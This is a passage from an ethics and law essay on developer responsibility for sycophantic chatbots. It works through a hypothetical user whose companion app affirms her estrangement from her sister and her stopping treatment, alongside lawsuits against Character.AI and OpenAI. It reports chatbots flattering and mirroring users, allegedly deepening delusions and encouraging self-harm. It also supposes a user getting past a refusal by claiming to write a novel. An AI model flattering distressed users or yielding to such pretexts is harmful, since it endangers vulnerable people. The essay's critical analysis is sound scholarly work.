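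Similarly, Mara might want the app to agree with her tonight and also want to be someone who can bear to hear that her sister misses her. If she had told the app about both wishes, it should have given more weight to the one she had thought about. But that might have been the wish for agreement, since a woman whose family has always criticised her may decide after long reflection that she wants one place where nobody does. A developer that claims to know what users "really" want could use that claim to override almost anything they ask for.

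When she asked the app not to argue with her, it could have asked whether she still wanted to be told when she seemed to be unfair to herself. If she had said yes, the app would have had her permission to question what she said about being a burden. If she had said no, the developer would have had a better defence than it has now. Because the developer never built in such a question, neither it nor we can be sure whether "never argue" was her considered wish.

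### Consent during a crisis

Feinberg argues that the graver the possible harm and the harder it is to undo, the surer we should be that a person understands a choice and is fit to make it. We would let a drunk man choose the next song but not sell his house. Mara may have been well enough to choose the app's tone even if she was too ill to decide about her treatment. She also gave the instruction before the conversation turned to her treatment, so the developer can't assume she meant it to apply to that decision.

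A crisis can also affect the judgement that consent depends on. Feeling like a burden is common in depression, so Mara's illness may have contributed to both her belief about her sister and her wish that nobody would dispute it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Even if he wanted ChatGPT to agree with him while he was delusional, he might not have wanted that when he was well.

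Mental illness doesn't invalidate every choice, though. Doctors generally assess whether a patient can make a particular decision, and many people with depression or bipolar disorder run their own lives well. An app that refused to follow instructions from anyone who mentioned a diagnosis would insult those people and discourage others from mentioning theirs. Mara's crisis therefore weakens the developer's defence mainly for replies about grave decisions, and only once she had shown signs of being unwell.

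### When the app shapes the wish

A company can't fully defend itself by saying that it gave users what they wanted if its product changed what they wanted. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the "preferentist" approach, which treats people's preferences as an adequate stand-in for their values. They argue that people form preferences from values, norms and reasons, which a record of someone's choices may not capture. They would instead have an AI system meet standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake agrees on. For a companion app, that could mean asking what we expect of a good confidant, as well as which reply a user liked.

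Satisfaction scores can mislead. Suppose one app agrees with its users and another questions them. Each has 100 new users, of whom 60 want agreement and 40 want questions. After three weeks, 85 users of the agreeable app want agreement, and 60 users of the questioning app want questions. Both companies can now report that most users have the kind of app they want. But 25 of the satisfied users of the agreeable app, and 20 of the questioning app, changed their minds while using it. We can't learn from the scores which change was good for them.

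Friends, teachers and novels also change what we want, and we don't usually object. A change is more worrying when the person wouldn't accept it if she understood how it came about. People who used a sycophantic chatbot for several weeks came to find dealing with other people more of an effort, which could make them want the chatbot more. Few people would choose that effect in advance. But Mara made her request for no arguments at the start, before the app had much chance to influence her, so this objection doesn't weaken it. The objection would apply to anything she asked for in the third week.

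### How pleasing someone can wrong them

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes two kinds of people who please others too much. The obsequious person praises everything and never objects, because he doesn't want to cause anyone pain. The flatterer does the same for money or some other advantage. A good companion also prefers to give pleasure, but will cause a little pain if going along with someone would do that person serious harm.

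In *Programmed to please*, Turner and Eisikovits (2026) use this distinction to compare the chatbot to the obsequious person and the companies that profit from it to the flatterer. This explains how the app's agreement could serve somebody's interests even though the app had nothing to gain from Mara. The comparison suits a company that encourages agreement because it knows agreement keeps users coming back, but a company that sincerely tried to reduce sycophancy and failed wouldn't be a flatterer in Aristotle's sense. They also call the problem "distinctively intractable" because it originates in reinforcement learning from human feedback and economic pressures make it worse. That seems too pessimistic, given how widely chatbots differed when Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent them the same messages.

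The harm that Turner and Eisikovits describe is partly epistemic, in that it affects what a person knows and how well she can find things out. Mara may treat the app's agreement as a second opinion when it mostly repeats her own. She then becomes surer that she is a burden without having learned anything about her sister. This harm can occur even if the belief is true, because she would still be more confident in it than her evidence justified.

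The moral harm concerns Mara's relationships and her character. Turner and Eisikovits argue that a sycophantic chatbot can't be a true friend in Aristotle's sense, which involves caring about the other person's good. The psychologist Anat Perry says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that advice from real people can cause "social friction", which is unpleasant, "but we learn from it". The app comforted Mara, but if she had spoken to her sister, she might have had an awkward conversation and learned how to handle the next one.

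*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) argues that people who treat a chatbot as an equal fail to respect themselves, even if they enjoy the conversation, because it can't recognise anyone's rights. When you tell a stranger to take his foot off yours, you treat him as someone who can recognise your right to complain, and he can respect you by moving and apologising. A chatbot can only produce the apology. The paper's conclusion seems too strong, since people say "thank you" to machines and talk to the dead without obviously degrading themselves. But a chatbot's inability to recognise rights does matter for blame. If a friend had encouraged Mara to avoid her sister, Mara could later have demanded an explanation from the friend. The app can't give her a real explanation, so the company should.

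Many users, including some with suicidal thoughts, say that affirmation helps them. Van der Rijt and colleagues acknowledge that some people report deep and positive attachments to companion chatbots. Simanaitis (2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University warns that less sycophantic chatbots might seem less empathetic and usable. Meng adds that people flatter one another too, so a chatbot that flatters may not be so different from a person.

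These reports don't prove that the benefit lasts, because someone harmed by flattery might also say it had helped her. But they are good evidence that people would lose something they value if developers made every chatbot blunt. Developers may be able to keep much of that value without endorsing everything a user says, since the effects in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues came from taking the user's side rather than from a warm tone. The Oxford result suggests this won't be easy, since training for warmth also increased agreement with false beliefs. A developer should therefore test whether its app can be kind to someone like Mara without agreeing that she is a burden.

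### Credit, blame and the user as victim

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued that people can deserve blame for harmful AI-generated text even when they would deserve little credit for good text. Credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice, but carelessness can be enough for blame. A student who hands in an essay written by a chatbot deserves little praise for its quality. But if she publishes it unchecked and it falsely accuses someone of a crime, she can't excuse herself by saying she barely worked on it.

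The argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues doesn't show that Mara deserves blame for acting on the app's replies without checking them, because they apply it to people who use AI-generated text in ways that harm others. Two of them give the examples of spreading misinformation and failing to check a text's accuracy in the University of Oxford's *Tackling the ethical dilemma of responsibility in Large Language Models*. A man who climbs a ladder without checking it and falls has been foolish, but he hasn't wronged anyone else, as he would have if he had lent it unchecked to his neighbour and it broke.

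Mara also read the text rather than publishing it. We can expect journalists to check a chatbot's claims before printing them, since that is part of their job. It is less reasonable to expect someone in despair to check a claim that she is a burden, because despair makes the claim believable. The asymmetry therefore doesn't justify blaming Mara for her own hospital stay. It may apply to how she treated her sister, who could reasonably want an explanation or an apology, though Mara's illness might excuse her.

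The argument is harder for the developer to answer. Some companies advertise the comfort their chatbots provide as an achievement of the product but attribute the harm to misuse by the user. If Porsdam Mann and colleagues are right, these companies have the standards backwards, because a company has to do something to earn credit for the comfort, such as careful design and testing, while carelessness is enough to make it blameworthy for the harm.

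### What the request changes for Mara

Mara's request only modestly reduces the developer's responsibility for the break with her sister. She made the decision to break off contact, knowing that she had asked the app not to object. If it had simply kept quiet while she complained about her sister, she would have little reason to blame the company. But the app also approved of her decision, and nobody had told her how readily it would do so. Her request makes almost no difference to any responsibility the developer has for her stopping treatment, because she never asked for support with that and was by then probably unwell.

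If Mara were 15, her request would count for very little. Altman told the Senate that children need "a much higher level of protection" than adults, even if a service then won't do things they want. He also said that OpenAI couldn't identify children perfectly. That limitation may excuse a developer if a girl lied convincingly about her age and nothing in her messages gave her away, but not if its app chatted with her about her homework for three weeks and went on treating her as an adult. A rule requiring a parent's permission wouldn't help much either if the company never checked whether her parents had given it.

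**If the app had warned her,** the effect would depend on the warning. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) criticise Character.AI for reminding users that its chatbots aren't real people, and Replika, a companion app, for warning that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". They accept that such warnings can be sensible and that users bear some responsibility, but argue that companies use the warnings to avoid changing the design. They ask why teenagers can freely use apps misleading enough to need such warnings.

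A specific warning could shift a good deal of responsibility to Mara, though the criticism is fair for general notices. Suppose, when she asked the app not to argue, it had told her it would now agree with her even when she was wrong, and that she shouldn't rely on it for decisions about her family or health. If she was well at the time and understood this, she would bear much more of the responsibility for the break with her sister. But the warning wouldn't entitle the developer to ignore clear signs of a crisis two weeks later.

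Mara's choice would count most if she had defeated a safeguard on purpose. Suppose the app refused to support her stopping treatment, and she got the answer she wanted by claiming to be writing a novel. She would have known that the developer was trying to prevent that reply. If she was thinking clearly, she would bear most of the responsibility for relying on it.

Responsibility also depends on how easily she got round the safeguards and on her state of mind. When a bank questions a suspicious payment, a customer under a fraudster's influence may say that the money is for a relative. Banks know that victims of fraud tell such lies, so a check that accepts any explanation gives them little protection. A developer should similarly expect some people in crisis to try to get round its safeguards. The developer would keep much of the responsibility if one sentence about a novel was enough, but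 very little if the app had refused a dozen different attempts before she found a way through.

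## Author or manufacturer: what the developer is answerable as

What a restaurant is answerable for depends on how it harms a customer. If its menu wrongly says a dish contains no nuts, the restaurant is answerable for a false statement. If there is glass in the soup, it is answerable for a dangerous product, and in many legal systems it has to pay even if the cook took every care. If the customer slips on a wet floor, it is answerable for careless service, but it has a defence if the staff did everything reasonable to keep the floor dry. The developer keeps most of its responsibility even though Mara asked for an app that never argued, but we still have to decide whether it is answerable as the author of the app's words, the manufacturer of the app, or the provider of a service.

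Authors are answerable for what they say but have wide freedom to say it. A columnist may advise all her readers to cut off any relative who makes them unhappy. A reader who follows the advice and regrets it can complain to her but will rarely win damages. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most speech from lawsuits as well as censorship.

Manufacturers answer for how they make a product. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product, even if those people can't prove that anyone was careless. The usual reasons are that the manufacturer can best make the product safe and can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers. A defect may be a mistake in one copy, such as a cracked bottle, or a flaw in the design that every copy shares. Mara's complaint would be about a design defect, because the same model talks to everyone who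 uses the app.

In design defect cases, strict liability is often close to negligence, because many American courts ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost, a test similar to the Hand formula. It would still help Mara, mainly because the court would judge the app and not the people who made it. She could compare the app with a less agreeable one and wouldn't have to find out which manager had ignored which report.

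A service provider must take reasonable care, so Mara would have to show that the company was careless, for example by never testing long conversations. If she won, the company would usually deserve some blame, whereas a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defect even if nobody there was to blame.

### Chatbots as fictional characters

*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbot companies with authors. It draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who argued that reading fiction is like a children's game of make-believe. A prop in the game determines what the players should imagine, as when a cup stands for a stethoscope. A novel is also a prop, so anyone who reads Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* has to imagine that its hero, Myshkin, has epilepsy.

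On this view, a chatbot's text is also a prop, but one that responds, so the user and the chatbot fill in the story together. A 28-year-old woman called Ayrin set up ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend, Leo, and chose his personality. ChatGPT then added that Leo had two other lovers. Ayrin said she didn't believe he was real, but that "the effects that he has on my life are real". This would explain how a chatbot can influence people who know it's a program, just as a novel can make us cry over someone who never existed. The University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* describes another study with a similar view.

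The paper's title refers to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), a novel whose hero dies by suicide. Young men reportedly did the same after it was published, and researchers now call this kind of imitation the Werther effect.

Arvan (2023), in *(When) Are Authors Culpable for Causing Harm?*, tries to answer questions like whether Goethe was to blame. He adapts five legal ideas: liability, burden of proof, legal causation, *mens rea* (the state of mind of the person who caused the harm) and reasoning by precedent. He also asks whether authors can be culpable when readers misuse their ideas, and what precautions would protect them from blame.

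Under a minimal standard that Voinea and colleagues take from Arvan's work, we have a duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee would contribute to harm. By this standard Goethe has a good excuse, since he had little reason to expect the deaths and couldn't change the copies people had already bought. In a later edition he did add a verse in which Werther tells the reader not to follow him. A novelist writing a similar book today would know about the Werther effect, so she would have more reason to describe the death carefully.

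### Less control over each reply, more responsibility

The table shortens the comparison that Voinea and colleagues make between novels, video games and chatbots.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control | Complete while writing, almost none after publication | Sets the rules and can change them through updates | Sets the personality and the limits, and can change them after release, but doesn't fix each reply |
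| Fictional world | The same for every reader | Partly fixed, partly shaped by play | Changes with each message |
| User's part | Reads and interprets | Acts within the rules | Helps to write the story |
| Shape of the experience | Separate sittings and an ending | Varies, but most games have stopping points | Always available, with no natural end |

A novelist decides every word that her readers see, and a chatbot company decides hardly any. We might therefore expect the company to be less responsible than the novelist for what happens to its users. Voinea and colleagues argue that it is more responsible:

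1. People are responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person in their place could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it.
2. A novelist can't watch her readers or alter the books on their shelves.
3. A game developer can see patterns in how people play and change the rules. Riot Games, the maker of *League of Legends*, used data on players' behaviour to identify abuse and intervene automatically.
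4. A chatbot company can monitor individual conversations and intervene while they are still going on. It can also change the chatbot for everyone, as Replika's maker did when it cut back erotic role-play after its chatbots had sexually harassed users.
5. The company can therefore foresee and prevent more harm than the novelist can, so it has more responsibility.

A company gives up control over a chatbot's individual sentences but keeps control over the system that produces them, which is the control that matters for preventing harm. This argument doesn't imply that a company becomes more responsible by losing control.

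Voinea and colleagues also blame companies for making the fiction "leaky". A novel has covers and chapters, which remind us that we are reading a story. A chatbot usually appears in what looks like an ordinary messaging app, remembers what the user told it last week, and may say "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday". They think companies have a commercial reason to blur the boundary between fiction and reality, and can foresee that some users, such as children and teenagers, will lose track of it.

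### Was Mara pretending?

The idea of make-believe fits Ayrin's case better than Mara's. Leo's other lovers exist only in the story, so ChatGPT couldn't be wrong about them. But Mara's sister is a real woman, and the app's claims about what would be good for her were true or false whatever Mara imagined. Voinea and colleagues allow that users bring facts from their lives into the fiction, but Mara wanted to know what to do about her sister, not to use her as material for a story.

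It also fits companion apps better than general assistants. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. If someone asks a chatbot about history in the afternoon and about his own despair at midnight, there is no obvious moment at which he starts to pretend. One user of a chatbot that imitated a dead man, quoted by Voinea and colleagues, said "I guess I wanted to pretend it was really him". But some people in crisis clearly aren't pretending, such as the 26-year-old woman who became convinced that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT.

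Voinea and colleagues could answer that such cases show how badly the fiction spills into real life. That may be right, but then their case for the company's responsibility depends little on the idea of fiction, because the company can monitor and change the app whether its users are pretending, deluded or just asking for advice.

The idea matters more for their remedies. They want companies to keep reminding users that the chatbot is fictional, as Character.AI does with its notice that "everything Characters say is made up". They also suggest that chatbots use less first-person language and rely less on memory. Reminders might help someone who has begun to think of the chatbot as a person. They would probably do less for Mara, who could know that she was talking to a program and still think it was right about her sister. Telling people that an AI had written a reply made little difference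 in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

### Does the power to monitor create a duty to use it?

A phone company could listen to its customers' calls and would sometimes hear people in danger, but few of us think it should. So being able to monitor people can't be enough to create a duty to do it.

A chatbot company is in a different position because its own system produces half of the conversation. It is more like a charity that runs a telephone helpline. We would expect the charity to check, at least occasionally, that its volunteers weren't giving callers harmful advice, and we would blame it if it had never listened to a call. The charity has this duty because its volunteers talk to vulnerable people, and being able to listen to the calls allows it to carry out the duty.

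It matters where a developer's duty to protect users comes from, because a company can give up its power to read their conversations. Suppose Mara's developer encrypts all conversations so that its staff can't read them, and then claims it can no longer be responsible for what the app says. If the duty came only from that power, the claim would succeed. But if it comes from running a system that talks to people in distress, the company still has to protect them in some other way, such as by testing the app more thoroughly before release or limiting what it will agree with. Encryption may still be a good choice, since many people confide in an app because they think nobody will read what they write.

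The duty also doesn't require the most intrusive kind of monitoring. Software can check a conversation for signs of danger without any employee seeing it, and a company can count how often its chatbot endorses harmful beliefs without knowing who its users are. Voinea and colleagues accept that automatic monitoring struggles with sarcasm and idiom and that some harms will remain unpredictable, and they don't ask companies to prevent every bad outcome. But they think withdrawing companion chatbots may be the responsible choice if the chatbots keep causing grave harm despite serious efforts to make them safer.

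### Löhr's dilemma

If the company isn't the author of each reply, perhaps nobody is. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this creates a new kind of responsibility gap. When you tell a friend that a bank opens on Sundays, you owe it to her to be right, and she can complain to you if she finds it shut. Promises and orders also create obligations between particular people. If a chatbot tells her the same thing about the bank, it isn't clear whom she could complain to.

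Several philosophers hold that the company speaks through the chatbot, as a client speaks through a lawyer. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology and the chocolate. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer.

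Löhr thinks this answer fails for open-ended conversation. He imagines a future Alexa that learns from its owner over a year or so. If it wrongly says that the sun is shining, we can't reasonably resent Amazon, which didn't choose the sentence and couldn't have predicted it. If the mistakes continue after Alexa should have learned better, Amazon answers for selling a defective product, but it still isn't the speaker. So either chatbots don't say anything, in which case we have no words for what they do, or they say things for which no human speaker answers, in which case we would have to extend our idea of responsibility to the chatbot itself. Löhr finds the second more attractive.

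Blaming the app would do little for Mara. The app could produce an apology, but it couldn't pay for her treatment or lose anything by being wrong, and a company might welcome the blame shifting to its software. Löhr's example also depends on a machine that learns in its owner's home, so that its mistakes are part of teaching it. Most chatbots today don't learn that way. They may keep notes about a user and reread the conversation, but the developer trains the underlying model, so saying that the app was still learning would be a poor excuse for three weeks of agreement.

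Treating the developer as a manufacturer is also less mysterious than Löhr suggests. A fuel gauge doesn't assert that the tank is half full, but a faulty one can mislead a driver, who can then blame the manufacturer. Mara's app was like a gauge that showed whatever level the driver hoped for. On this view, the company is answerable for selling her a product that seemed to tell her things about her sister, even though nobody told her anything.

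The comparison with a fuel gauge is imperfect because people use chatbots to find and discuss ideas, including ideas about religion and politics. They have an interest in hearing ideas that a court or a government might dislike, so judges have been cautious about treating words as parts of a machine.

### From a mushroom book to Character.AI

The leading American case on dangerous information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. A federal appeals court ruled that they couldn't hold the publisher liable under product liability law, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The judges worried that people would be afraid to share ideas if they had to pay for every harmful mistake.

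But the judges in *Winter* made room for exceptions. Earlier courts had treated charts for pilots as products, and the judges explained that such a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom book was more like a book about how to use a compass. They also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot is hard to classify because people use it both as a tool and as a source of ideas.

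In an early test case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The company argued that Garcia was complaining about harm from speech. According to its argument, reproduced in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), product liability law doesn't apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas".

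In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She noted that courts had refused to treat video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* as products when people blamed the games' ideas for violence and other harm. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, because the complaint was that the app distracted drivers.

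Garcia's complaint was partly about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and partly about design. She alleged that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and used characters with human mannerisms. Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product insofar as the claims came from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. The inclusion of human mannerisms among the design claims is important for mirroring, because a chatbot's mannerisms are largely the way it talks.

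### Whose speech, if anyone's?

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The company relied on its users' right to receive speech, so it didn't have to claim to be the author. Conway agreed that it could defend its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

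She found guidance in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court. Barrett had suggested that when a website's owner decides to exclude a message and uses an algorithm to do it, the algorithm carries out the owner's expressive choice. Barrett thought the position might be different if the algorithm simply gave each user whatever it predicted that user would like, which is close to what a mirroring chatbot does.

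After the ruling, Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, announced in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the outputs "are not protected speech", but the judge had left that question open. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court will decide it in this case, and *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* describes it as unresolved.

The free-speech organisation FIRE gives the best reason not to answer this question too quickly. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), written for the same case, FIRE warns that if AI output has no protection, the government will have "almost limitless power" over what information these systems may give people. A state that disapproved of divorce, for example, could forbid chatbots to explain how to get one. Private lawsuits could also push developers to remove any view that somebody dislikes.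 This danger is serious, but it doesn't mean that free speech should protect every decision about how a chatbot works, just as a newspaper's right to publish its opinions doesn't excuse it from keeping the brakes of its delivery vans in order.

Even if courts treated developers as authors, people harmed by chatbots might not gain much. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement, and lost in 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court gave weight to OpenAI's many warnings about errors. Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would sometimes invent things. The court rejected this argument because it would amount to strict liability, which Georgia's defamation law doesn't allow. If Mara sued the developer as an author, she might lose for the same reasons, and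 she would also have the problem that the app gave an opinion, not a checkable falsehood.

### Social media and the ChatGPT cases

Thousands of American families and school districts have sued social media companies over features they say are addictive. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that the platforms were not products under product liability law. She thought it made more sense to treat a platform's dealings with its users as a continuing course of conduct, and she allowed a negligence claim to proceed. The same year, a federal court in California found that some of the alleged defects were similar enough to defects in physical goods to support product liability claims.

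Kuhl's approach would make Mara's developer something like a service provider, and the first trial under that approach showed that this can be enough to hold a company liable. The plaintiff, a young woman known as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Clyde & Co's *Navigating the first-instance Judgments in Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) reports that TikTok and Snap settled with her just before jury selection, leaving Meta and YouTube to face trial. In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent.

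One verdict doesn't decide the roughly 1,000 other cases in the same proceeding, and chatbots differ from social media in ways that might matter. Meta can say that other people wrote the posts its users saw, but Mara's developer can't say that about the app's replies, because its own system produced them. But a jury may find it harder to separate a chatbot's design from its words than to separate endless scrolling from the posts.

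The California suits against OpenAI should eventually test whether a chatbot's developer is answerable as an author or a manufacturer. A San Francisco County Superior Court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), coordinated the suits, but its title doesn't mean the court has decided that ChatGPT is a product. The lawyers who asked for most of the cases to be combined allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous by design. They list "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" among its faults, along with its memory, human mannerisms and constant availability.

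As far as public reports show, no judge in these cases has yet ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product, and neither has the federal judge in a case about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused in April to pause the case, which includes claims of strict liability and negligence. He was deciding whether to wait for a related state court case, not whether the claims were sound. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI told a Florida court, in suits over the Florida State University shooting, that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

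### Software as a product in Europe

That argument will be much harder to make in the European Union. The new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, defines software as a product. This includes AI systems, whether they run on a user's phone or on a company's servers. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so the illness that put Mara in hospital could count, although the break with her sister would not count by itself.

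Several of the directive's rules seem well suited to chatbots. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to provide an update that safety required. Voinea and colleagues similarly argue that a company remains responsible because it can still change the chatbot. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be too difficult for technical reasons. Both powers would help Mara, since only the companies involved could rerun her conversation on the old model.

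However, the directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from what counts as a product. A European court will have to treat Mara's app as a product, but may still have to decide whether her complaint is about the software or the information it gave her.

### When the design is a way of talking

Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations in Garcia's case were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Taken by itself, this reasoning could cover almost anything a chatbot says, because all of its output depends on its design. A developer could become liable as a manufacturer for an app that accurately explained a pessimistic philosopher. But the opposite rule, that anything conveyed in words is content, would be just as bad, because a developer could then make its app as sycophantic as it liked and defend the result as an idea.

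One way to distinguish design from content is to reverse the user's opinion and see whether the reply changes too. Suppose an investigator reruns Mara's conversation 1,000 times, and in 900 runs the app's reply supports her keeping away from her sister. The investigator then changes Mara's messages so that she wants to visit her sister, keeps the facts about the sister the same, and runs the conversation another 1,000 times.

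If the app now approves of the visit 900 times, it is approving whatever Mara proposes rather than expressing a consistent view of the sister, and that is a design fault. The mushroom book, by contrast, gave every reader the same information, even those who hoped it was wrong. If the app approves of the visit only 100 times and otherwise keeps recommending distance, its advice is more like that of the columnist who wants people to drop difficult relatives, and a complaint about it would be at least partly about an idea.

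Consistency shouldn't protect a company completely, though. An app that told every patient to stop treatment would express a consistent view and still be a terrible product. It also helps to ask whether the company could remove the danger without banning an opinion. The app could have asked Mara how her sister saw things, and she would still have been free to hear any view about families. A rule that chatbots must never approve of leaving one's family would take that freedom away, and would be wrong for people whose families abuse them.

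The table applies these questions to five complaints that Mara might make, some of which add details to the original case.

| Complaint | Design or content | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The app applied "never argue" even to decisions about treatment | Design | The fault is in how the app handles an instruction, whatever the user's opinion |
| It gave her no way to report a worrying reply | Design | A missing button expresses no idea |
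| It told her that keeping her distance would be kind | Both | The sentence gives an opinion, but the app would probably have approved of the opposite plan too |
| It said that it had missed her when she skipped a day | Both | The words affected her, but the company chose to let the app claim such feelings |
| It accurately summarised a book arguing that adults owe their families nothing | Content | She asked for the book's ideas and received them |

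Mara's strongest complaint is that the app applied her instruction without exceptions, because a court could decide it without judging any opinion. Her complaint about the reply on keeping her distance is closer to what hurt her, but she would need evidence that the app would have approved of almost anything. If the company refused to let her test this, she would have to rely on other evidence, such as similar conversations with other users.

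The developer would also be an author in the ordinary sense if its staff had written any of the words. If an employee had written the message about missing Mara and set the app to send it to anyone who stayed away for a day, the company would have chosen that sentence and known when people would receive it. It would then have to answer for the sentence as well as for the app.

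## Why a developer may owe care to a user in crisis

A manufacturer must not sell Mara an app that harms her, but it may not have to help her with trouble she was already in. If a woman pushes a man into a river, she has plainly wronged him. People disagree more about a woman who has a rope in her bag but walks past a drowning man. In Germany she would probably be committing a crime, while in most of the United States she would be breaking no law.

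The phrase "duty of care" can cover both a duty not to make things worse and a duty to help. The first would forbid the app to tell Mara that avoiding her sister was kind, and the second would require more, such as suggesting someone she could call. American courts may soon have to decide how much care a chatbot company owes. Three of the suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) filed against OpenAI in October allege negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and a company can be negligent only towards someone it owed a duty of care.

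### Creating the danger

A builder who digs a hole in the pavement must fence it off. If a pedestrian still falls in, he must help her out, even if passers-by have no duty to. Similarly, a developer that trains an app to agree with almost anything has created a danger for people in despair. It must try to reduce that danger and must help the people its app has endangered.

This argument doesn't obviously cover people whose crisis has nothing to do with the app. Suppose a man who has never used a chatbot opens a general assistant and types that he wants to die. The developer did nothing to cause his crisis, so on this argument it owes him no more help than anyone else does, though it still mustn't make him worse.

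A developer often can't tell which users its product has endangered. A builder who hears a cry at night near a hole he dug should go and check, even though the person may have tripped over something else. A developer that knows its app harms some people in despair has the same reason to respond to all users in despair.

### Inviting people to rely on a chatbot

*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) starts from the philosopher T.M. Scanlon's principle that if you deliberately lead people to form expectations you know they will rely on, you take on obligations about those expectations. Lange imagines a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and hears about the client's fears and family. The adviser can't then excuse herself by saying she never formally promised anything. If she was following her firm's scripts for building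 intimacy, the firm has obligations too, because it designed the method, knew what effect it would have and profited from it.

A companion app's developer is in the same position as the firm. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the features that make Replika good at forming bonds, including a lasting memory, a consistent persona and emotional mirroring. General assistants can invite attachment in smaller ways. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) mentions chatbots that seem to pause to think or use phrases like "I remember".

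Lange argues that a company's terms of service can't cancel the expectations its chatbot has created, even if they disclaim any such relationship, just as a line in the adviser's contract wouldn't cancel what months of her conduct had led the client to expect. Users who know they are talking to an AI can still come to count on it, because the developer designed it to have that effect. Lange seems right about the terms of service, though a clear warning in the conversation could change what a user expects.

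The argument is weaker on the question of what people rely on a chatbot for. A man who keeps the radio on all night relies on the station for company, but he doesn't expect it to send help if he falls ill. Mara might likewise have relied on the app only for kindness.

Reliance can still create a duty to help if it keeps other help away. If an onlooker shouts "I've got him" and the others on the riverbank go home, the onlooker has to carry out the rescue or call them back. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". That participant may have been lonely before using the app. But Mara's app encouraged her to keep away from someone who might have helped, so its developer can't easily claim that helping her was other people's responsibility.

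### Helping when it costs little

The man who opens an assistant for the first time hasn't come to rely on it, and the developer didn't cause his despair. The best argument for helping him comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who holds that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* summarises his example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most of us think a passer-by should wade in, even if it ruins her clothes. The developer would give up much less by having the assistant write a few sentences that encourage the man to contact someone.

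But Singer's principle applies to everybody, so it can't explain why a developer would have a special duty. Cliffipedia's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* quotes Singer's remark that the principle makes no distinction between being the only possible rescuer and being "just one among millions". Under it, the man would have the same complaint against a developer that ignored him as against anyone else who could have helped as easily. The developer may still be the only one who can help, because at three in the morning the man may not have told anyone else.

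The cost also depends on the kind of help. A few sentences cost almost nothing, but trained staff who could talk to every user in distress would be expensive. Singer's full principle might require a rich company to pay for the staff anyway. A more modest duty of easy rescue would require only the cheap measures, but for every user.

### Turning away people who have nobody else

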